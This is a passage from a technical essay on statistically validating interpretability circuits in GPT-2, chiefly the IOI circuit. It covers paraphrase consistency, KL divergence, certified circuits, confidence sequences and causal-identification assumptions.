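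Treating the prompts as independent would hide this. With 200 prompts per wording and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each wording, the interval would be 0.76 to 0.80, which looks like a clear pass.

The interval describes the average score over wordings. A 95% range for the score on one new wording is much wider, from 0.15 to 1.41. Both calculations are only approximate because they assume roughly normally distributed scores, which is doubtful with four scores near 0.87 and one at 0.41.

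### What a clean record rules out

A researcher can also ask how often the circuit fails. Suppose a pass means a faithfulness score of at least 0.70. If a share *q* of all wordings would fail, then *n* independently drawn wordings all pass with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Wordings tested, all passing | Upper limit on the share that would fail |
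|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five passes out of five are therefore compatible with a circuit that fails on almost half of all wordings. Passing all 15 of the new templates that Mechanistic Validity recommends would lower the limit on the failure rate to 18%. A limit of 5% requires 59 wordings if all pass and 93 if one fails. In the example above, where one of five wordings failed, the limit is 66%.

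Harder wordings also provide more evidence. Kaur measures the evidence from an unbroken run of passes by comparing how likely the run is for a sound circuit and for one that depends on its template. Suppose a sound circuit passes 99% of wordings, while a template-dependent circuit passes 90% of mild rewordings, such as a change of verb. The sound circuit is then only 1.6 times as likely to pass five mild rewordings in a row. If the template-dependent circuit passes only half of the wordings that restructure the sentence, the sound circuit is 30 times as likely to pass five of those in a row. It would take about 36 passes on mild rewordings to provide as much evidence.

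Estimating these rates requires a positive control, a case where the test should detect a problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues built one for their comparison of circuits. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, and their method detected both the structural and the functional difference. They also report that their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage as small as 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

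### Where the wordings come from

The upper limit is valid only if the wordings are independent draws from a defined population. For IOI, a researcher might list 20 sentence structures, 15 verbs and both name orders, then sample combinations at random. The result would apply to that list. Kaur points out that passing every prompt sampled from one distribution puts no limit on failures in another, because the failures could be concentrated in prompts the test rarely or never includes.

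Paraphrases from one author or one language model may not meet this condition. A writer has favourite constructions, so each new version is likely to resemble the previous ones. If 59 wordings are minor variants of ten sentence structures, and all variants of a structure pass or fail together, the upper limit rises from 5% to 26%.

Kaur found a similar narrowness in two benchmarks of harmful requests, whose prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Part of this gap must come from the benchmarks' shared subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having few authors. Using several authors and models, or adapting sentences from existing text, would broaden a set of paraphrases but wouldn't make it a random sample of all wordings.

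If a researcher filters out every wording that the full model handles badly, or that breaks the rules for matching clean and corrupted prompts, the result covers only the kinds of wording that remain.

### Held-out wordings and fixed thresholds

Researchers must not use the test wordings to find the circuit, even informally. If a researcher investigates the wording that produced the score of 0.41 and adds the heads that the circuit was missing, that wording has become part of the discovery data. The repaired circuit must then be tested on a new set of wordings.

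The researcher should also choose the score, the pass mark, the number of wordings and the rule for discarding a wording before seeing any results. Suppose a circuit fails on 20% of wordings. It has a 33% chance of passing all five wordings in a set, but a researcher who tries three separate sets and reports the best has a 70% chance of finding one with no failures. Trying several pass marks or types of ablation creates the same problem. Kaur recommends pre-registration, which means publishing the sampling plan and decision rule in advance.

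Besides the mean and the coefficient of variation (CV), readers need the circuit's score on its worst wording, the full model's score on each wording, and the scores of random circuits of the same size on the same wordings.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, the researcher chooses in advance what share of random circuits the real circuit must beat, then counts how many it beats. The formula for a clean record also applies here. If the circuit beats all of 29 random circuits, the researcher can be 95% confident that it beats at least 90% of such circuits. If it beats all of 100, the number Bayat Makou and colleagues used for each comparison, that share rises to at least 97%.

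Scores on different wordings may also not be comparable. Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* tests this by scoring several circuits on each set of prompts and comparing how the circuits rank. It treats a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong evidence that the score has the same meaning on both sets, and one below 0.7 as evidence that it doesn't. A drop that affects every circuit equally leaves the rankings unchanged, so the project's script also compares the absolute scores.

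### Watching results and hunting for failures

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. But researchers often check early results and stop when the answer seems clear. If they check five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that the researcher updates after every sample. The probability that all the intervals contain the true average is at least 95%, so the researcher can stop sampling at any time.

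The more efficient version tracks an imaginary gambler for each possible value of the true average. Each gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets on whether the next score will be above or below their value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every value whose gambler hasn't reached $20.

A researcher can also use the method to search for counterexamples, for example by drawing 70% of the interventions from the planned distribution and 30% from those that seem likely to fail. Weighting each score by the intervention's probability under the planned distribution, divided by its probability under this mixture, keeps the estimate centred on the average over the planned distribution.

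The guarantee requires that each score lie between 0 and 1, that the inputs be independent draws from a declared distribution, and that the researcher choose how to sample each intervention before seeing its score. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the researcher has to cap it, which hides how bad the worst failures are.

Asiaee tested the method on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small by restoring the circuits' attention heads in corrupted runs. The table shows how many samples the betting method needed to certify an average recovery.

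| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Samples to certify 0.90 | Samples to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

A simpler method needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 for the 13-head circuit. But a more precise estimate doesn't make the test stricter. The three heads are name movers, so restoring them can recover the right name without showing how the model selected it.

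Asiaee also evaluated compressed versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. When each internal unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image, the best version that kept half of one layer's units matched the original on 99% of trials. At a 50% chance, it matched on only 69%. A certificate therefore applies only to the interventions the researcher declared. In these tests, searching for failures was valid but no faster than random sampling. To show that one compressed network's fidelity was below 0.70, the best search strategy typically took 118 samples, compared with 88 for random sampling.

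The guarantee covers paraphrases only if the declared input distribution includes them. Asiaee describes the IOI inputs only as sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store", so the certificates in the table are not evidence about other wordings. If a researcher draws repeatedly from 15 templates, the certificate covers the average over those 15. To cover a larger population, the researcher needs to draw a new wording for each sample. This requires many wordings, since even an exact copy of the digit network needed 64 samples to certify a fidelity of 0.90.

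The theorem covers searching among interventions but not among inputs, so it doesn't apply when a researcher searches for difficult wordings. The same weighting could probably be extended to wordings with known probabilities, but the result would still be an average, and a certified average of 0.95 could include scores of zero on 5% of wordings.

### Guarantees about the circuit's structure

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead offer a guarantee about which components belong to a circuit when the dataset changes. Their method works with any search algorithm:

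1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random, with a fixed probability such as 95%, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each edge.
3. Keep an edge if the search selects it in more than, say, 90% of runs, with a statistical margin for the limited number of runs. Exclude it if the search rejects it equally often, and otherwise make no decision.

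At these settings, the guarantee covers any nine additions, deletions or replacements of prompts. A run leaves out all nine affected prompts with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%, and the changes can't affect those runs. They can therefore alter the result in at most 37% of runs, so an edge that the search selected in more than 90% of runs must still appear in a majority. In general, with deletion probability *p* and cut-off τ, the guarantee covers up to *r* changes, where *r* is the largest whole number for which *pʳ* is at least 1.5 − τ.

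Anani and colleagues claim that the certified circuit itself stays the same, but their proof shows only that the majority decision does. Suppose the search selects an edge in 91% of runs, and someone adds a prompt that makes the search drop that edge whenever a run includes it. Only the 95% of runs that delete the new prompt are unaffected, so the edge's share falls to 86%. That is below the cut-off, so a new certification would leave the edge out.

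The experiments on GPT-2 small used 100 prompts per task to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. "IOI-Hard" uses longer prompts.

| Task | Changes covered | Edges in ordinary circuit | Edges in certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 9 | 30% | 13% |
| IOI-Hard | 42 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Greater-than | 50 | 4% | 1% |

Both kinds of circuit gave the right answer on every test prompt. On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuits were at least as accurate as the others, with the largest gain on IOI-Hard (91% compared with 85%). The researchers tried nine combinations of deletion rate and cut-off and reported only the best, so the reductions in size are probably optimistic.

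The larger guarantees also use a deletion rate of 99%. With 100 prompts, an average of one prompt is left per run, and about 37% of runs would have none, so the result depends partly on how the software handles an empty dataset.

Replacing a prompt with a paraphrase counts as one change, so the guarantee covers rewording any nine of the 100 IOI prompts, but not all of them, as a paraphrase test does. It also concerns only structure, meaning which edges the search returns, so it can hold even if those edges are useless.

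### Stability scores and reporting

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* proposes a simpler check, which is to repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, along with the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. The paper tentatively suggests requiring a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 to call a circuit stable, though its own bootstrap average was only 0.56.

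An ordinary bootstrap resamples prompts, so an explanation could pass on a dataset with only one template, which provides no evidence about wording. Resampling whole templates would solve this if there are enough of them.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measures stability across the researcher's own settings by pruning one graph at several thresholds and keeping only the edges that survive every time. In the main example, this reduced 25,478 edges to 625, but the strictest threshold alone also left 625, so the consensus added little there. Parekh notes that stability measures agreement between settings, not whether an edge has the causal role it appears to have.

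Whatever statistic a study uses, readers need enough detail to recalculate it. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for AI models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. For a paraphrase test, the necessary details are:

- the population of wordings, the sampling method, and every discarded wording with the reason;
- the number of templates, the number of prompts per template, and an estimate of ρ;
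- the score, type of ablation, pass mark and stopping rule, and whether the researcher fixed them in advance;
- the circuit's score on every wording, next to those of the full model and random circuits;
- an interval or upper limit that treats each independently drawn wording as one observation.

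## What does passing both checks add to a causal claim?

A circuit passes both checks if, in a well-designed test, its faithfulness is high and steady across many wordings and its next-token probabilities are close to the full model's. The ablations behind these scores are already causal evidence. Passing the checks strengthens the causal claim by making two rival explanations less likely: that the circuit works only on one template, and that it reproduces only the two logits the researchers scored. It doesn't establish that the circuit is the only explanation, or that its parts have the functions researchers assigned to them.

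### Stability and causal explanation

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives a reason to care about stability. Roughly, X causes Y if intervening on X changes Y and the relation between them holds over some range of changes. For example, the weight hung from a spring explains how far the spring stretches, because the relation holds for many weights and in many settings. A causal relation doesn't have to hold everywhere, and this one breaks down if the weight is too heavy, but a relation that holds over a wider range explains more.

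Geiger and colleagues model their explanations of a neural network's predictions on this kind of causal explanation. Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism* applies it to ablation. An intervention should be "surgical", meaning that it affects the output only through the chosen component. Setting a component to zero may not be surgical, because the unnatural value can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the component's normal function. The project also tests stability by adding noise to a component at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its usual standard deviation. If the logit difference falls smoothly as the noise grows, the causal relation is stable over that range.

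The noise test varies the intervention and keeps the prompts fixed, while the paraphrase test does the reverse. Woodward's account gives a reason to want both, because a head could respond smoothly to noise on one template and have no effect on another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that an edge's effect varies considerably even between prompts for the same task, so a stable average doesn't guarantee a stable relation on each prompt.

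The KL check extends the effect that the circuit has to account for, from the gap between two logits to the whole output distribution.

Passing either check is informative only if the rival explanation would probably have failed it. Passing on mildly reworded prompts is therefore weak evidence, and KL divergence tells us less beyond the logit difference when the model gives almost all its probability to the two scored tokens.

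### The four outcomes

The table applies when the researcher measures consistency with a task score, such as the recovered logit difference, and KL on the original wording.

| Consistency | KL | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The circuit isn't tied to one template or to the two scored tokens |
| Pass | Fail | The circuit may explain the task choice, but not the rest of the output |
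| Fail | Pass | The circuit matches the model on the original wording but lacks something it needs on others |
| Fail | Fail | The circuit is incomplete even on the original wording, or the ablation disrupts it |

A circuit that passes only the consistency check can still support the narrow claim that GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" as the circuit describes, but not a claim to explain the model's full prediction. It's worth checking the prompts with the highest KL before making even the narrow claim. On the IOI circuit's worst prompts, the circuit chose the wrong name, so the high KL did not come only from irrelevant words.

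If a circuit passes only the KL check, the causal claim may need to cover fewer wordings. The model might use another mechanism for the new wording, or it might no longer do the task. The full model's score on each wording helps tell these cases apart.

The components may still matter when an explanation fails both checks. Mechanistic Validity compares each component's patching effect with the KL divergence under causal scrubbing. When both are high, the components matter but the hypothesis is wrong about how. When both are low, Mechanistic Validity infers a distributed mechanism in which no single part is decisive. This inference needs a control, because an easy task or redundant components could produce the same pattern.

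A circuit can pass both checks and still fail to match the model's full output distribution on reworded prompts. For example, it might recover 90% of the logit difference on every wording and have a KL of 0.05 nats on the original wording, but 1 nat on all the others. It would pass because KL was computed only on the original wording. Computing KL on every wording, and reporting the mean and the worst value, would reveal the mismatch.

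### Why size and specificity matter

The full model, treated as a circuit, passes both checks with a KL of zero on every prompt and a faithfulness of 1 on every wording, but it explains nothing. A good circuit with thousands of unrelated edges added will often pass too.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* warns that "a large enough chunk of any model reproduces any behavior". But large random circuits did poorly in Shi and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the chunk also has to contain the right edges.

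*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size. This control is necessary but doesn't detect useless edges. A circuit with 50 essential edges and 5,000 useless ones would still outperform most random sets of 5,050. To find the useless edges, the researcher has to remove edges from the circuit and see whether anything changes.

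The survey also includes a measure of specificity, which neither check covers:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on all tested behaviours

Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the tested behaviours, including the target. Each effect is the absolute change in score when the researcher ablates the circuit. Suppose ablation lowers the score on the target, IOI, by 3 and each of three control scores by 0.2, all on comparable scales. The specificity is then 3/3.6, or 0.83. Ablating the whole model would damage all four behaviours about equally, giving a specificity of about 0.25.

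### Several explanations can pass

Even if a small circuit beats every random baseline, other circuits may also reproduce the model's behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

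They then looked for logical descriptions of each circuit. They worked through the layers, listing the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations, given the descriptions of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had 536 valid descriptions on average, for a total of 45,543 across all circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. In interchange interventions, 159 ways of matching these algorithms to the network's neurons predicted every result correctly, including some for each algorithm.

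The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

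These counts don't directly show how many circuits would pass both checks. Accuracy is a looser standard than KL, so some of the 85 circuits might give noticeably different output values. An exhaustive count also treats a circuit and a slightly larger one that contains it as two explanations. The 536 descriptions of a single circuit are a more serious problem. They refer to the same neurons and connections, so running the circuit gives the same KL and scores on every input, whichever description is right. Causal scrubbing could reject some of them, but the 159 matches had already passed a test that, like causal scrubbing, swaps activations.

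The networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently. But the two IOI circuits share few edges, which suggests that the problem persists at the scale of GPT-2.

In a series of online posts about a toy network, *poking and editing the circuits* describes two candidate subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, that match the full network equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. An earlier post, *how far can observation take us*, had concluded that agreement on outputs isn't enough to choose between candidates. The paraphrase check may have the same limitation, since it also looks for agreement on a wider range of inputs.

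*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then tests the subcircuits by exchanging activations between clean and corrupted runs. Several candidates score perfectly when their own activations are exchanged. Exchanging the activations outside each subcircuit distinguishes them, and number 34 scores best. The rest of the network can't restore the behaviour without number 34, and corrupting the rest doesn't destroy the behaviour. But versions of number 34 with the same neurons and different connections all score the same, so even these tests leave more than one possible explanation.

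### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often confuse validation with identification. A validation score measures how well a proposed mechanism fits the results. Identification requires an argument that the results support this mechanism over its rivals, and that argument always rests on assumptions. For activation patching, they list three:

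- **Circuit completeness:** the chosen components account for every causal pathway.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

The KL check mainly supports the third assumption, because it scores the whole output. The paraphrase check can reveal a missing pathway that matters on some wordings, but a pass can't rule one out. Neither check tests pathway exclusivity. Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that patching a direction in activation space can have the expected effect even if the model's behaviour doesn't normally depend on it. If an intervention activated the same dormant pathway on every wording, a circuit could pass both checks even though the model doesn't normally use that pathway.

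Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to find out how common the confusion is. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three did so partly. In a second audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

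The second audit adds little evidence about missing sections, because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where a section on assumptions wouldn't appear. The first audit searched the main texts, but it used a single coder and a hand-picked sample. It also records no falsifiability test for the original IOI study, although Wang and colleagues ran a knockout test that could have contradicted their claim of completeness, and the hardest version of that test did contradict it.

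The argument doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu recommend that researchers state their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. For IOI, this would mean looking for parallel pathways as well as reporting faithfulness.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reach a similar conclusion from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. It has three levels:

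1. **Association:** does a head's activity correlate with the answer?
2. **Intervention:** does changing the head's activity change the answer, on average over a set of prompts?
3. **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, would the answer have been different if the head's activity had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues put circuit discovery at the second level, where an ablation supports a claim about an average effect on the tested prompts. The ablation doesn't show that the circuit is the only mechanism, or that a particular answer depended on it. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports.

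By this standard, a claim that passes both checks still doesn't reach the third level. Paraphrases add prompts to the average, and KL divergence adds tokens to the measured outcome.

Mechanistic Validity puts causal scrubbing and interchange interventions at the third level because the researcher must specify an alternative input and predict what will happen. Joshi and colleagues, however, present both methods as ways to get from correlation to causation, which is the step from the first level to the second.

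The levels are harder to separate in neural networks than in medicine. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without a drug, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one head's activation changed. In a deterministic network, the second run gives the counterfactual outcome for that head, prompt and replacement value. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proves that a language model's probability distributions at all three levels take the same form if one conditions only on the root variable of the causal model, although the distributions still have different meanings.

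Joshi and colleagues' position therefore seems too strict for claims about individual components on known prompts. It is more convincing for claims about abstract variables such as "the position of the repeated name". A researcher can't change that variable inside the network without first assuming which activations represent it. Causal scrubbing tests the assumption by swapping activations, but a different label for the variable might allow the same swaps. Mechanistic Validity accepts that a low KL under causal scrubbing doesn't establish that the hypothesis is unique or that its variables have the right names.

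The conference abstract of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also describes predictions about unseen examples as counterfactual claims. In that looser sense, a paraphrase test provides counterfactual evidence, because it checks a prediction on prompts the researcher hadn't used. This evidence covers only the wordings in the test and others drawn in the same way.

### Causes that both checks can miss

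A circuit can also pass both checks while omitting a real cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough, so the bottle still breaks if one throw is removed. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's has no effect, but his would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example of preemption, because their full effect appears only after a researcher removes the regular heads. As in the earlier OR-gate example, a circuit that contains only one of two sufficient causes can match the model exactly.

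Mueller recommends using varied prompts that don't all come from a few templates. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political ones, and both make country names more likely. They may seem interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but questions on other topics can reveal the difference. Paraphrases are less likely to reveal it because they keep the same content. A search for missing causes therefore needs new content as well as new wording. Mueller also suggests increasing a component's activation on prompts where it is normally inactive, in addition to ablating it where it is active.

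It is unclear how often simultaneous causes are a problem in practice. Mueller found documented cases of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

The two checks can also help with a problem Mueller describes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, one head may affect a second, which affects the output, without the first having any overall effect on the output. Testing each connection separately therefore isn't enough to confirm a chain. Both checks test the circuit's final output, so they add evidence that its parts work together.

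### Useful without being unique

One reply to these objections is that an explanation can be useful even if others fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same experimental predictions. If two circuits predict the same result for every intervention on new prompts, it may not matter which one a researcher uses.

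Joshi and colleagues object to a similar defence of practical success. They argue that success on one test supports a broader conclusion only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail elsewhere. Their argument is a good reason to make the predictions more specific, but it doesn't require proof that only one explanation exists.

Suppose two circuit explanations for IOI pass both checks. The first says that the model finds the right name mainly by the position of the repeated name, and the second that it does so mainly by the repeated name's identity. Both predict "Mary" on an ordinary paraphrase. But if a researcher patches in a position signal that indicates the other name, the first predicts a large fall in the logit difference and the second a small one. Running this experiment on new sentence frames tests both the mechanism and its stability.

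Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* turns this idea into a procedure. A researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it on models that weren't used to develop the explanation. The researcher then runs controlled interventions and tests on a different distribution.

Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to remove a behaviour by disabling a circuit. Even if the circuit predicts every output correctly, the behaviour will remain if the model has a backup circuit.

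### Are the two checks independent evidence?

How much the second check adds depends on how likely a bad circuit that passes the first check is to pass the second too. Suppose a bad circuit has a 30% chance of passing each check. If the results are independent, it has a 9% chance of passing both. If the same flaw determines both results, that chance is 30%, and the second check adds nothing.

The two checks target different flaws, but both compare the circuit's output with the full model's, and they often use the same ablation. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name belongs at a certain point in the sentence, which could improve a circuit's results on every wording and also lower its KL divergence. Miller and colleagues found that changing the ablation can greatly change the IOI circuit's score, so passing both checks would be more convincing if the circuit also passed them with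 a different ablation method.

Mechanistic Validity divides evidence into six families (causal, structural, representational, behavioural, information-theoretic and measurement) and classifies both checks as behavioural. According to its *Behavioral Evidence*, two behavioural tests can increase confidence that a result is robust but provide little evidence about the mechanism, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Its *Design Principles* adds that more evidence of one type can't make up for a lack of another. Studying the heads' weights would provide more independent evidence, since it doesn't involve ablation.

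The checks are more causal than this classification implies, because each score comes from an intervention. Causal scrubbing also tests what the components represent. If a hypothesis implies that a component's value doesn't depend on wording, the researcher can swap that component's activations between paraphrases and measure the KL divergence. This tests both completeness and stability, and is more informative than testing the circuit's output for each separately.

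Barez and colleagues place the checks in a broader framework with five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether a method's importance scores match the components' actual causal effects.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the components account for.
- **Stability:** whether the findings hold across paraphrases, random seeds and settings.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific.
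- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people predict or correct the model.

Consistency across reworded prompts is a test of stability. A circuit's KL divergence is best classified as a test of completeness, although it also bears on sufficiency. The survey treats no single dimension as enough, and passing both checks leaves necessity, specificity and human interpretability untested.

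The survey's formula for paraphrase consistency differs from Mechanistic Validity's. For each prompt, it is:

paraphrase consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect / mean of the squared effect)

Here the effect is the change in the model's score when the researcher ablates the circuit. The formula therefore measures whether the circuit's necessity is stable, while the test in Mechanistic Validity measures whether its sufficiency is stable.

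The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation. A CV of 0.3, Mechanistic Validity's threshold for template dependence, gives 0.92, which looks reassuring. If the five scores in the earlier example (0.88, 0.85, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.41) were ablation effects, the formula would give 0.95 despite the clear failure on one wording.

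### The verdict on the IOI circuit

Mechanistic Validity rates the IOI circuit "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". These are the second and third of its five tiers. The second tier, *Verdict Tier 2*, requires evidence that removing the circuit changes the behaviour more than removing random components does. The third tier also requires evidence of sufficiency, specificity, consistency and reliable measurement.

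The table lists the main gaps in the project's assessment and whether passing the two checks would fill them.

| Gap | Test needed | Would the two checks fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Ablate the circuit and measure other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement; ablate their circuits and measure IOI | No |
| Confound control | Repeat the analysis with other types of ablation | Only if the checks use several types |
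| Reliability | Repeat the measurement on resampled prompts and report an interval | Only with repeated measurements |
| Alternative exclusion | Find rival circuits and an intervention that separates them | No |
| Steering | Amplify the circuit's signals and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted | No |
| Robustness | Try other syntax, sentence lengths and natural text | Partly, through paraphrases |
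| Output coverage | Measure more than the logit difference | Yes, through KL |
| Other models | Look for the same structure elsewhere | No |

The project is inconsistent about sufficiency. In its case study, the circuit passes because it recovers 87% of the logit difference, but Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* defines "causally suggestive" as a tier where sufficiency isn't established. *Verdict Tier 3* reports that the circuit's recovery falls below 50% under resample ablation, which may explain why. However, when Conmy and colleagues used resample ablation on individual edges, the circuit kept 79% of the logit difference. So whether the circuit reaches the project's minimum of 70% depends on both what the researcher ablates and which replacement values they use.

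The case study also misuses the 87% sufficiency score as evidence of necessity by reporting it as the drop caused by ablating the circuit.

The failure to rule out alternatives may be more serious than the verdict implies. Mechanistic Validity calls a claim "underdetermined" if several non-overlapping circuits have equivalent necessity effects and no test can distinguish them. The two IOI circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found nearly fit this description, but they share some edges, and a more specific intervention might still distinguish them.

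The published IOI circuit's KL is too high for a good match on the project's scale. A revised circuit that passed both checks would have stronger evidence of robustness and account for more of the model's output. It would still need tests of specificity and reliability to reach the project's third tier.
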